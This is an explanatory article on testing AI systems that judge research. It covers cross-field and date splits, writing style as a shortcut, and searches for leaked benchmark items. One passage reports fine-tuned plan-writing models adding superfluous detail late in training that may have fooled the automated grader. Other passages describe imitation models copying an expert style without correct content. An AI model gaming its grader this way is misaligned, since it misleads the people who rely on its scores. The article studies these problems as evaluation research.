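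Tong and colleagues assign papers to fields by their primary arXiv category, and some of these categories overlap. Their fourth field, "Others", includes statistical machine learning, image processing, and systems and control, while computer science includes machine learning, computer vision, and another systems and control category. Training a judge only on computer science therefore exposes it to many papers like those in "Others", so its score there is weak evidence of transfer to an unseen field. Mathematics and physics are better tests, although they also include categories close to computer science, such as optimisation and computational physics.

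The same problem affects a separate test on 160 pairs from the biology preprint server bioRxiv. "Others" also includes arXiv's quantitative biology categories, although Tong and colleagues describe biology as entirely absent from the training data. Two of those categories, genomics and neuroscience, are also subjects in the bioRxiv test. Even with this overlap, the judge trained on all fields scored 70.6% against the untrained model's 65.0%, a difference of nine pairs that could be due to chance. In the earlier version, the judge scored 71.2% on 160 biology pairs and the untrained model 45.0%, so the reported gain shrank almost entirely because the untrained model's score rose.

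### Other measures of reception, and controls for author and topic

A judge might learn something specific to citation counts, such as which subjects have the most active authors, so Tong and colleagues also tested the judges on other measures. They used 611 pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, where the right answer was the paper with the better reviews. The 30B model's accuracy improved from 76.8% to 87.7%. These pairs are easy because they come from the top and bottom tenth of submissions each year, with a median gap in review scores of 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. ICLR also publishes its reviews online, so some may have been in the pretraining data. Another 599 pairs use Altmetric scores, which track attention in news, social media and policy documents. Tong and colleagues report that the judges' improvement extends to these other measures.

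The judges see no author names, but they may be able to guess them. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 the titles and abstracts of 34 recent papers on language processing and asked for one senior and one early-career researcher who work on the topic. At least one of the two was an author for 53% of the papers, compared with 12% when the model was given only five keywords. A strong judge could therefore infer that a paper comes from a famous group and predict many citations for that reason.

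To control for this, Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs of papers. Both papers in a pair are linked to the same computer science professor and come from the same quarter and subcategories. This holds one senior author and institution constant within each pair, though the other authors may differ.

Another 245 pairs control for topic more closely than subcategories can. The two papers in each pair come from the same year and subcategories, and their text vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, so a judge gains less by choosing the more fashionable subject. The study reports that the judges' gains persist under both controls, but acknowledges that these cannot remove every bias in citations. The topic control also doesn't address topic leakage, because it matches the papers within a test pair without separating them from the papers in the training set.

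### Research plans in unfamiliar fields

Transfer between fields also appears when models write research plans. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used a language model to extract research goals from papers, along with ten requirements that a good plan for each goal should meet. They then fine-tuned copies of a 30B Qwen3 model by reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the original grading the plans. They trained one copy on machine learning papers, one on medical papers and one on arXiv preprints from eight subjects.

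Three stronger models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, graded the final plans. The table gives the average share of requirements met, with the gain over the original model in points.

| Model | Machine learning goals | Medical goals | New arXiv goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 39.6% | 27.3% |
| Trained on machine learning | 31.4% (+5.8) | 41.2% (+1.6) | 31.2% (+3.9) |
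| Trained on medicine | 29.8% (+4.2) | 45.0% (+5.4) | 32.1% (+4.7) |
| Trained on arXiv preprints | Unclear | 40.9% (+1.3) | 30.6% (+3.2) |

The unclear entry is one where the published scores repeat the arXiv results exactly, apparently through a copying error.

Transfer was much stronger from medicine to machine learning than the reverse. The medical model achieved almost three quarters of the machine learning model's gain on machine learning goals, but the machine learning model achieved less than a third of the medical model's gain on medical goals. The medical model even did better on arXiv goals than the model trained on arXiv preprints. Goel and colleagues suggest that arXiv preprints may make poorer training material because they have not been peer reviewed.

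They attribute the medical model's high score in quantitative biology to the overlap between biological and medical research, which would be topic leakage. Gains in other subjects give some reason to doubt that this overlap explains much. The medical model gained 7.2 points in quantitative biology, but also 6.4 in economics and 6.2 in physics. The machine learning model likewise gained more in physics (5.0 points) than in computer science (4.0). Shared subject matter cannot explain gains spread this evenly, so the models had probably learned something that applies to plans in general.

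The fine-tuned models may have learned how to design a sound study, or they may have learned what graders like to read. Goel and colleagues found that plans contained more superfluous detail late in training, which may have fooled the grader, so they stopped training before that point. Machine learning experts preferred the fine-tuned model's plans to the original model's in 70% of comparisons, but they assessed only the machine learning model in its own field. In medicine, the evidence comes from automated graders, which disagree with one another. GPT-5 and Gemini preferred the medical model's plans to the original model's in 61% and 69% of cases, while Claude did so in only 28.5%. A topic split cannot distinguish general ability from writing habits that work in every field.

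### Crossing the two splits

Date splits and topic splits each miss something that the other can detect, so it helps to combine them. Researchers can sort test items by whether they appeared before the underlying model's cutoff or after its release, and by whether their field was in the fine-tuning data. This gives four cells. The table shows the scores that four imaginary models, each relying on only one thing, would get on paired papers under ordinary scoring, where guessing gets 50%.

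| What the model relies on | Old papers, seen field | Old papers, unseen field | New papers, seen field | New papers, unseen field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General judgement | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Recall from pretraining | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Cues specific to the fine-tuned field | 75% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Knowing which topics in that field were popular at the time | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

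Splitting old papers by topic does not distinguish general judgement from recall, because both models score 75% in both fields. Splitting papers in the familiar field by date does not distinguish general judgement from field-specific cues. Testing only on new papers from an unseen field would identify the model with general judgement but not show why the other three failed. The four scores together distinguish all four models.

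Real models rely on a mixture, and the cells differ in difficulty. Goel and colleagues' machine learning model has results that roughly fit the four cells. It gained 5.8 points on older machine learning papers, 1.6 on older medical papers, 4.0 on new computer science preprints and 5.0 on new physics preprints. The unseen field is medicine for the older papers and physics for the new ones, so the higher gain on physics doesn't show that the model's skills transfer better to new papers than to old ones. That comparison requires the same fields on both sides of the date.

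Even then, one field may be harder than the other. Researchers can deal with this by fine-tuning two models on equal amounts of data, one from each field, and testing both on everything. Each test item then comes from a seen field for one model and an unseen field for the other, so they can compute

field cost = (score of the model trained on that field) − (score of the model trained on the other)

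on the same items, once for old papers and once for new ones. A cost that stays the same across the date suggests lasting field-specific knowledge or cues. A cost that shrinks on new papers suggests that the model had learned things that have since gone out of date. Recall from pretraining largely cancels out, because both models started from the same one. It would show up as lower scores for both models on new papers, although harder questions or a recency effect could cause that too.

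This design needs many test items. With 250 pairs in each cell and accuracy around 80%, each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The change in the accuracy gap between fields from one model to the other combines four scores, so its margin is about 10 points if the errors are independent. Reducing that to 5 would take 1,000 pairs per cell. Testing both models on the same pairs helps if they tend to fail on the same ones.

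SciJudgeBench already has most of the data needed to split by field and date together. Its published cross-field scores come from the main test set of older papers, but the judges trained only on computer science could also be run on the 604 pairs from other fields in the 2025 set. The Qwen2.5 judges would suit this best, because all the 2025 papers appeared after those models were released. For the Qwen3 judges, only the pairs from September onwards are certain to be new. There are 194 of these across all fields, and splitting them by field would leave groups too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

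## Writing style as a shortcut, and how to test for it

Some stylistic cues are useful in every field and year, so splitting by date or topic doesn't remove them. They can inflate scores when a model judges existing texts, because it may choose the one that reads like past winners. They can also do so when a model writes its own text, because the grader may reward the text for sounding expert.

Researchers can check whether accuracy on a judging task depends on how the texts are worded, because the right answer is fixed. When the task is writing, style can mislead the grader, so they have to change how the text is graded.

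### Writing that sounds expert

In early 2023 many developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some reported that the results were nearly as good as ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested this with models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained mainly on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

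However, the training did not improve the imitation models' scores on tests of factual knowledge, academic subjects and programming, and sometimes lowered them. In one example, a model explained the difference between two machine learning methods in ChatGPT's usual layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', so grading with a stronger model would not have exposed the problem.

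Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model on about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote about facts from Wikipedia, its accuracy on such questions rose quickly towards ChatGPT's. These models are old, and a stronger base model might learn more from the same conversations.

Training models on written arguments gave similar results in later studies. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two methods would score higher on a given AI benchmark. As in SciJudgeBench, a pair counted as correct only if the model chose correctly in both orders. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 25.3% when it reasoned before answering. Training on 1,369 of GPT-5's arguments, all with the right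 conclusion, left it at 25.5%, and training on 170 explanations taken from papers raised it to 37.5%. A model trained on more than 10,000 pairs labelled only with the correct answers reached 77.1%.

Those training sets differ greatly in size. Wen and colleagues, who trained models to predict research outcomes, made a fairer comparison by drawing both kinds of training data from the same pairs. GPT-4.1 scored 51.4% before training, 77.0% after training on the answers alone, and 48% after training on its own arguments, even though they kept only the arguments that reached the right answer. A model can evidently learn to write scientific arguments without getting better at reaching the right conclusion. Mule and colleagues' model did improve, to 71.4%, when they followed training on the 170 explanations with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers.

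### Grading the content of a generated abstract

*PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on AI papers, includes a writing task in which matching the style alone gets a low score. The model receives the titles and abstracts of the earlier papers that a real paper relied on most, and has to write that paper's title and abstract. The grader then compares the result with the real abstract.

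Automatic grading often measures shared wording. One such measure is

ROUGE-L precision = (longest sequence of words found in both texts, in the same order) / (words in the generated text)

where other words may come in between. As Ai2's *PreScience* (2026), the announcement of the benchmark, points out, two abstracts can share much of their vocabulary and describe different work, or describe closely related results in different words.

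Ajith and colleagues therefore use a measure they call LACER, in which a language model rates how closely the two abstracts agree in meaning, from 1 to 10. The model is given automatically constructed examples of different scores, ranging from a related earlier paper to a paraphrase of the same contribution. On 250 similarity rankings by experts, LACER's rank correlation with the experts was 0.53, close to the 0.57 among the experts themselves. The correlation with the experts was 0.27 for ROUGE-L and 0.40 for BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning.

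| Abstract | LACER (1 to 10) | ROUGE-L precision | BERTScore precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of the earlier papers, picked at random | 4.31 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| OLMo 3 7B, fine-tuned | 4.03 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 8B, fine-tuned | 3.99 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

The two fine-tuned models score higher than GPT-5 on wording but clearly lower on content. They would have scored higher on LACER by copying one of the abstracts in their input. Part of their advantage on wording may come from writing shorter texts, since precision penalises long ones. On ROUGE-L recall, which divides by the length of the real abstract rather than the generated one, all three models score 0.16 or 0.17.

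GPT-5 was also the judge and might have favoured its own abstracts, but Ajith and colleagues report that other judges ranked the models similarly. A more basic limit is that LACER rewards closeness to the one paper that people actually wrote, so a good idea that nobody pursued gets a low score.

### Why date and topic splits leave style in place

Researchers' writing styles change slowly, so a cue that a model learned from 2022 abstracts will usually still work on abstracts from 2026. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, provide some evidence of how long such patterns last. They and other specialists sorted journals in each of eight fields into four tiers, from "exceptional" to "limited". A language model turned each article into a research pitch of 120 to 150 words without the results, the journal or the authors'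 names. Gong, Li and Zhou then fine-tuned models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. Guessing would score 25%, while the best model in each field scored between 55.0% (public administration) and 85.5% (psychology).

All the test articles appeared after June 2025. In management, a model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on them, and the same model trained on recent articles scored 58.3%. Patterns at least four and a half years old were therefore enough to achieve about two thirds of the recent model's advantage over guessing, even with a smaller training set. Those patterns could be sound judgement about ideas or habits of phrasing, and a date split rules out neither.

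A topic split removes only cues specific to one field. It leaves in place cues that can work in any field, such as a crisp statement of what earlier research missed. When Gong and colleagues tested their management models on the other seven fields, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 55.0% to an average of 37.9%, and the smallest Qwen3 model's fell from 59.2% to 32.4%. The remaining accuracy above 25% could again come from general judgement or general style.

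### Whether polish explains the journal results

Gong and colleagues argue that their models do more than read surface cues. If such cues revealed the tier, they say, models without the fine-tuning should have picked them up too, but Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged only 34.3% across the eight fields and GPT-5.5 only 30.9%. This argument is weak because a model that hasn't been fine-tuned may notice that one pitch is more polished than another but not know how polish relates to the four labels. Fine-tuning on the labels would teach it that relationship.

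The low scores also understate how well models can judge pitches without fine-tuning. Six of the eleven leading models tested in management never used the lowest tier. When Gong and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 two pitches at a time and asked which was better, it was right 76.0% of the time without fine-tuning and 84.3% with it.

The way they produced the pitches leaves the question open. They instructed the extracting model to preserve each article's exact terminology and level of theoretical sophistication, including "any lack of polish". This makes the pitches faithful to the articles, but it also preserves the stylistic cues that a test of judgement should remove.

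The paper's best evidence that models don't rely on polish is a test with shorter pitches, of 40 to 60 words, which left out much of the theory and the claims about the article's contribution. GPT-4.1's score fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, or seven pitches out of 120. The much smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so it had either depended heavily on something in the longer version or could not handle the new format. However, the short pitches came from the same extraction prompt, so they also kept the articles' terminology.

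A side experiment by Gong and colleagues also gives direct evidence that the pitches contain clues to the journal. When the prompt named well-known journal lists, the leading models' written reasoning often matched a pitch to a group of journals "by stylistic and topical cues". The researchers therefore left this prompt out of the main comparison. Naming the lists did not bring models without fine-tuning up to the level of the fine-tuned ones, but fine-tuning on thousands of labelled pitches could teach the same matching much more thoroughly. Some of the clues are about subject rather than style. For example, the sociology set includes tourism and hospitality journals.

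The study therefore does not rule out polish as the cue. A better test would be to rewrite every pitch in one style, with an instruction to even out the polish instead of preserving it, and then run the same fine-tuned models on the rewritten pitches.

### Direct tests for style

Researchers can start with a simple program that uses only surface features, such as word count, number of equations, reading difficulty and stock phrases. If it scores well above chance, the benchmark contains a shortcut, though this doesn't prove that a language model uses it. A low score rules out only shortcuts based on the features tested.

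Mule and colleagues' data show how strong such a baseline can be. Of their 869 test pairs, the newer method won 482 and the older one 185, and in the other 202 both came from the same year. A rule that always picks the newer method and tosses a coin for the rest would therefore expect to get

(482 + 101) / 869 = 67%

GPT-5 scored 61.1% on the same pairs. Although the descriptions give no dates, a reader who knows the field can often tell a method's age from its components. Newer methods do tend to win in AI research, but knowing this doesn't help in choosing between two new ideas, which is the kind of choice Mule and colleagues want their model to make. On pairs from the same year, their most accurate model scored 65.4%, compared with 77.1% overall.

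A second test uses only pairs that match in length and polish. Length is easy to measure, but polish has to be rated by people or a separate model judging the writing alone. Matching on other features, such as author and topic in SciJudgeBench, does not make two abstracts equally well written. Matching on length and polish also discards data, and it may discard real differences in quality, because people with a clear idea often write a clear abstract.

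Instead of discarding pairs, researchers can have one model rewrite all the items in the same format, length and tone, and check whether accuracy falls. The rewriter should not be told which item won, or it may describe the winner more fully. It must rewrite both items in each pair. Mule and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro restate only the winning idea, and their most accurate model's score rose from 77.1% to 80.4%. They took the small change as a sign of robustness, but the model may have favoured Gemini's prose. Rewriting only the losing idea would help settle this. If accuracy fell by a similar amount, the model would be responding to the rewriter's style.

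The last test sorts the items by whether a cue favours the right answer:

cue gap = (accuracy where the cue favours the right answer) − (accuracy where it favours the wrong one)

Mule and colleagues published these figures for several versions of their model.

| Training | Newer idea won | Older idea won | Gap | Longer description won | Shorter description won | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
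| Answers alone | 84.9% | 69.7% | 15.2 | 78.5% | 75.8% | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 77.6% | 73.0% | 4.6 | 78.7% | 66.3% | 12.4 |
| Explanations, then reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 60.5% | 17.7 | 77.4% | 64.7% | 12.7 |

The first row is what we would expect from the training data, in which the newer idea won 57% of the pairs and the older one 18%, while longer and shorter descriptions won about equally often. The model seems to have learned to favour newer ideas and ignore length. But two versions trained by reinforcement learning favoured longer descriptions even though length barely predicted the answer, so balancing a cue in the training data doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore it. Another version trained this way sometimes wrote that an idea was better because it was "more recent", although it had seen no dates.

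A gap does not prove that the model used a shortcut, because pairs in which an older method beats a newer one are exceptions, and a careful expert might find them harder too.

### Predicting which research idea will work

Wen and colleagues tested for surface cues more thoroughly than most. They built pairs of methods from papers at leading AI conferences that each compared several methods on the same benchmarks. They had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, summarise each method in a standard format and instructed it to leave out the results. Papers often describe competing methods briefly and unfavourably, so the summaries of those methods were based on the papers that introduced them. They counted the method that did better on most of the benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

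This gave 6,000 training pairs and 1,585 test pairs. People checked all the test pairs against the original papers. The share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5% over four rounds of cross-checking.

GPT-4.1's rise from 51.9% to 77% on the test pairs also depends on the both-orders rule. By the bounds given earlier, the model's ordinary accuracy could have been anywhere from 51.9% to 76.0% before fine-tuning, and was at least 77% afterwards. If it started at 76.0%, almost the whole gain could come from learning to ignore the order of the ideas. This is unlikely, because the model before fine-tuning would have had to change its answer when the order was swapped on every pair that it did not get right both times.

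The date split also required only one idea in each test pair to come from after GPT-4.1's cutoff. The other could be an established method whose strengths, weaknesses and past scores appeared many times in the model's training data. If the stated cutoff is right, that data cannot have included the comparison itself, which appeared in the later paper. But evidence that the older method is easy to beat would still help the system predict which idea did better. A human expert would use the same evidence, so this is legitimate, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how well the system would compare two entirely new ideas. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which both ideas came after the cutoff would show how much this matters.

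Wen and colleagues tested the model for three biases that mislead people. To test for recency bias, they compared accuracy on pairs won by the newer idea, pairs won by the older one, and pairs whose ideas appeared within three months of each other, and found little difference. They also found a slight bias towards longer descriptions. In the third test, they added the names of famous laboratories, such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, to the descriptions of the losing ideas, and accuracy stayed about the same. This last test is the least informative because the training descriptions probably seldom named a laboratory, so the model had little chance to learn that cue during fine-tuning.

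Wen and colleagues then used a language model to look for cues that nobody had thought of. In each of 500 rounds, they gave it five pairs of ideas, sorted into those the system had chosen and those it had rejected, and had it describe how the two groups differed. They checked each proposed difference across the whole test set and kept 289 that favoured the winner in between 25% and 75% of pairs. On average, the system scored 81.3% where the cue favoured the winner and 68.5% where it did not. For 34 of the cues, the second figure was below 62%. Typical examples were preferences for more complex ideas and for more specialised ones.

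The average gap of 12.8 points is modest, and Wen and colleagues conclude that the system is generally robust. However, testing cues one at a time cannot detect a model that adds up many weak ones. Imagine a judge with no understanding of research that counts 25 independent cues, each of which points to the winner in 57% of pairs, and picks the idea that most of them favour. Its accuracy would be

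Σ (k = 13 to 25) C(25, k) × 0.57ᵏ × 0.43²⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 76%

For any single cue, it would score about 82% on the pairs where the cue favoured the winner and 69% on the others. These invented figures are very close to the real ones, so the observed pattern could come from a system with good judgement and a few mild biases, or from one with no judgement at all. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out reliance on spurious features.

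Two other results suggest that simple shortcuts do not fully explain the models' scores. Fine-tuning the older GPT-3.5-Turbo on the same pairs raised its score only from 45.0% to 53.7%, and Wen and colleagues argue that an easy cue would have helped it more. Mule and colleagues also ran their models on Wen and colleagues' test set, without further training, and the best one scored 67.5%. That model had learned from descriptions produced by a different process, so quirks in how Claude wrote the summaries cannot explain its score, although cues that both datasets share still could.

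The last experiment used 35 research ideas that had never been online. A language model agent wrote half of them and language-processing researchers wrote the other half. Other researchers carried out each idea, which took 103 hours on average. Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline it was meant to beat and removed ties, leaving 33 pairs. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%). This is the cleanest test of contamination in the study, but the margin of error is about 16 points, so the result is consistent with both chance and the 77% on published ideas. The experiment also doesn't settle whether the system relies on writing style, because these ideas went through the same kind of summary as the others.

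### Judging newly written proposals

A benchmark builder can also control style by having new items written. *TASTE*, a benchmark from Anthropic by Baig, Joren and Benton, does this with proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that current tests miss. The model then polished every proposal in the same way, expanding it to 400 to 500 words and compressing it to between 200 and 250. It did this ten times, and a model chose the best version. The proposals have no citation counts or published results for a model to recall, and no differences in prose between famous groups and beginners.

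Ten AI safety researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They were instructed to focus on the concepts and not "just pick out LLM sounding text". Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with these labels 77% of the time.

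The best of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the weakest did so 41% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, and somewhat more in practice because several proposals appear in ten pairs each. Fable 5's score is therefore barely distinguishable from chance. These scores are not comparable with Wen and colleagues' 77%, because the models had no fine-tuning for the task and the labels are opinions instead of experimental results.

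Some distractions remained after the writing was made uniform. For some models, reversing the order of the two proposals changed the stated probabilities by an average of up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on pairs of proposals written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

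The wording probably affected the human labels too. When Baig and colleagues analysed the researchers' discussions, they traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal and another 6% to text that both found confusing. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could score better by learning that person's preferences. When given examples of earlier ratings, some models often based their justifications more on which techniques a particular researcher tended to like than on whether the project was worth doing.

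## Searching for leaked test items and testing with rewritten ones

Researchers can also look for the test items themselves, instead of inferring exposure from dates, topics or style. If they have the model's training data, they can search it. Usually only the developer has this data, although it is public for a few models, such as OLMo. Without it, researchers have to rely on what the model writes.

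### Matching sequences of words

The usual search looks for n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Suppose a benchmark contains this invented item, whose answer is 5:

*A ferry carries 40 cars per trip. How many trips does it need for 200 cars?*

The search program converts the question to lowercase and removes punctuation, leaving 16 words. It then indexes all 12 five-word sequences, starting with "a ferry carries 40 cars" and "ferry carries 40 cars per", and looks up each five-word sequence from the training documents in that index. If a homework forum has the same question but ends it with "to move 200 cars", the first 13 words still match. They contain 9 of the 12 sequences, so the overlap is 75%. With eight-word sequences, the overlap is 6 out of 9, or 67%. Longer sequences produce fewer accidental matches, but a small edit breaks a larger share of them.

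Some sequences are better evidence than others. "How many trips does it" could come from any number of pages, while "ferry carries 40 cars per" almost certainly comes from this item. Many programs therefore weight each sequence by its rarity, typically with

weight = log(D / d)

where D is the number of documents and d is the number that contain the sequence. The overlap is then the weight of the shared sequences divided by the weight of all the sequences in the item.

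Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *IronLLM*, used weighted five-word sequences to check the pretraining data of a small model that the carmaker Xpeng built for robots and cars. Their program retrieves documents that overlap with a test question, keeps those with a retrieval score above 0.3, and computes

score = 0.75 × (question overlap) + 0.25 × (answer overlap)

An item counts as contaminated if its score is at least 0.8 or its answer overlap is at least 0.5. The team settles borderline cases by hand and with rules for each benchmark. If all the sequences in the ferry question had equal weight, the forum page would score 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 = 0.81 if it gave the answer, which is enough to count, and 0.56 if it didn't. A perfect copy of the question without the answer scores only 0.75, so whether it counts depends on how the team treats borderline cases.

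*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a much larger search. The developers matched eight-token sequences, extended each match token by token, and deleted every document that scored 0.85 or more. This removed 88,625 documents, and most matches were with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. No dataset had matches in more than 0.026% of its documents, but a share that small can cover much of a benchmark. The 966 documents that matched GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, contained 5,218 matches with its test questions.

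The developers searched for test items from 208 benchmarks but removed matches only for the 18 on which they report results. An outsider who tests the models on any of the others may therefore be using items that were in the training data.

### What a word search misses

A search for shared five-word sequences would miss a version of the ferry question about how many crossings a boat with room for 40 vehicles must make to move 200 of them. It would also miss an Italian translation, or a worked solution that consists of "200 ÷ 40 = 5, so five trips". *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) also lists discussions and synthetic data among the material that can point to an answer after developers have removed exact copies.

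The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search will not find paraphrased or translated items. This matters because about 10 trillion of their training tokens are synthetic, and a program that writes exercises may start from a benchmark problem. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another training corpus, makes a less careful claim. Its developers found matches in 243 of about 62 million documents, removed them, and called the result "contamination-free inputs". Their search supports only the narrower claim that the corpus contained few near-exact copies of the nine benchmarks they checked.

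Spiesberger and colleagues measured how much such filters miss. They ran published filters on test items paired with training texts that a language model had judged to state the same task in different words.

| Filter | Codeforces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word sequences, as used for GPT-3 | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
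| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the filters tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

The pairs came from Olmo 3's training data, which its developers had already filtered, so many of the easier cases were probably gone. But the filtering also missed exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, was in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, and the Olmo team had reported scores on that benchmark. The team has since corrected the error.

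### Matching by meaning

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) proposed a two-step search for reworded test items. First, a program turns every text into a vector and picks out the training texts closest to each test item. A strong language model, GPT-4 at the time, then judges whether each of these texts is a rewording of the item. The second step is necessary because texts on the same topic also have similar vectors. For example, a training question about ferry fares would be close to a test item about ferries even if it didn't reveal the answer.

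Yang and colleagues searched IronLLM's fine-tuning data in much the same way. They had a language model judge every pair with a cosine similarity above 0.8, and then had people check the result. A pair counted only if both texts had the same meaning and tested the same thing. But they searched the pretraining data only for matching words, so they would have missed a reworded test item among its 6.2 trillion tokens.

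The amount of computation required is one likely reason. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight powerful chips to compute vectors for 260 gigabytes of text, which covered all of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data but only 1% of its pretraining data. Even so, they found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. If they had checked only the closest text to each Codeforces problem, instead of looking further down the list of similar texts, they would have found duplicates for only 28.4%.

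These figures probably undercount the duplicates, because the judge missed up to 30% of some kinds. But some of the duplicates may not deserve to be called contamination. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text if learning from it would be enough to solve the test item, even if the text poses a more general task. For example, one MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list. Any large collection of Python code will contain such a function, and a student who learned to write one from a textbook would not have cheated.

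The search can still miss translations of test items and text derived from them. A translation's vector matches the original's only if the embedding model has learned both languages well. The vector for a fragment such as "200 ÷ 40 = 5" may be far from the vector for the ferry question, and a judge who sees only the fragment cannot tell where it came from.

Once a search has flagged some items, developers can compare the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the rest. Yang and colleagues did this for eight benchmarks. The largest drop was on GSM8K, from 78.6% to 76.9%, and they conclude that contamination had little effect. However, the size of the drop depends on the share of items flagged, f:

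original score − clean score = f × (score on flagged items − clean score)

If the search flagged half the items, a drop of 1.7 points means the model scored 3.4 points higher on the flagged items than on the rest. If it flagged a tenth, the difference was 17 points. On MBPP, the score rose from 45.0% to 47.3% without the flagged items, so the model did worse on the problems it may have seen. Those problems were probably harder, so this comparison mixes the effect of exposure with that of difficulty.

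### Models with planted test items

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) trained pairs of models from scratch on the same web text to measure how exposure to test items affects scores. For one model in each pair, the researchers added test items to the text, choosing the number of copies of each item at random, from 0 to 256. Zhang and Stadie later re-analysed the published scores of the pair with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, averaging the results over MMLU and three tests of everyday reasoning. The table shows how many points higher the model with added items scored, after correcting for the small difference between the two models on items with no copies.

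| Copies of each item | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy (points) | 1 | 7 | 21 | 38 | 40 |

The gain from a single copy could be due to chance. Most of the possible gain appears by 64 copies. All the planted text made up only 0.016% of the training tokens.

These numbers don't transfer directly to current models. Wei and colleagues found that the same number of copies had less effect when the model trained on more text, and K2-Horizon's models trained on 15 to 22 trillion tokens. But larger models memorised text from fewer copies. Timing also mattered. Small models given the planted text only in the first quarter of training had not retained it by the end, while those given it only in the last quarter retained more than models given it throughout. A leaked item is therefore probably more harmful in the fine-tuning data, which comes last, than in an old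 web crawl.

The evidence on reworded items is mixed. Wei and colleagues also trained Hubble models on paraphrases of MMLU questions, and these models failed to answer the original questions. Spiesberger and colleagues got the opposite result with fine-tuning. They mixed 500 reworked versions of 125 MuSR puzzles into a set of 10,000 training examples and trained on the set ten times over. Three models fine-tuned on this mixture scored 13 to 17 points higher on those 125 puzzles than the same models fine-tuned without the reworked versions, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 puzzles. Part of Olmo's gap arose because the model fine-tuned without the puzzles got worse during training. Reworded items may have helped here and not in Hubble because they were repeated and came late in training.

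### Asking a model to complete an item

An evaluator who doesn't have the training data can give the model the start of a test item and ask for the rest. If a model receives "A ferry carries 40 cars per trip. How many trips" and continues with "does it need for 200 cars?", the item was probably in its training data, because nothing in the opening points to 200. A model can often complete stock phrases without having trained on the item, so the evaluator needs a comparison. In a 2023 test of this kind, Golchin and Surdeanu used two prompts, only one of which named the benchmark and the part of it that the item came from. If naming them brought the continuation closer to the original, the model had probably learned the text as part of that benchmark.

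A successful completion is strong evidence that the model has seen the question, but it doesn't show that the model knows the answer or scores higher because of it. A failed completion is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the question. In one of the Hubble models, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised the probability that the model gave to the text, but it took 16 copies to make the model noticeably better at reproducing passages word for word. Developers may also train a model not to recite long texts. Evaluators can test the probabilities directly, although such tests have their own problems.

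Marker strings, usually called canary strings, allow a similar test for a whole benchmark. In 2022 the researchers behind BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, put a unique string in its files so that developers could leave every document containing it out of their training data. A model is very unlikely to produce the string by chance, so one that can recite it almost certainly trained on a document that included it. According to *reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can recite the BIG-bench string, as some earlier models could.

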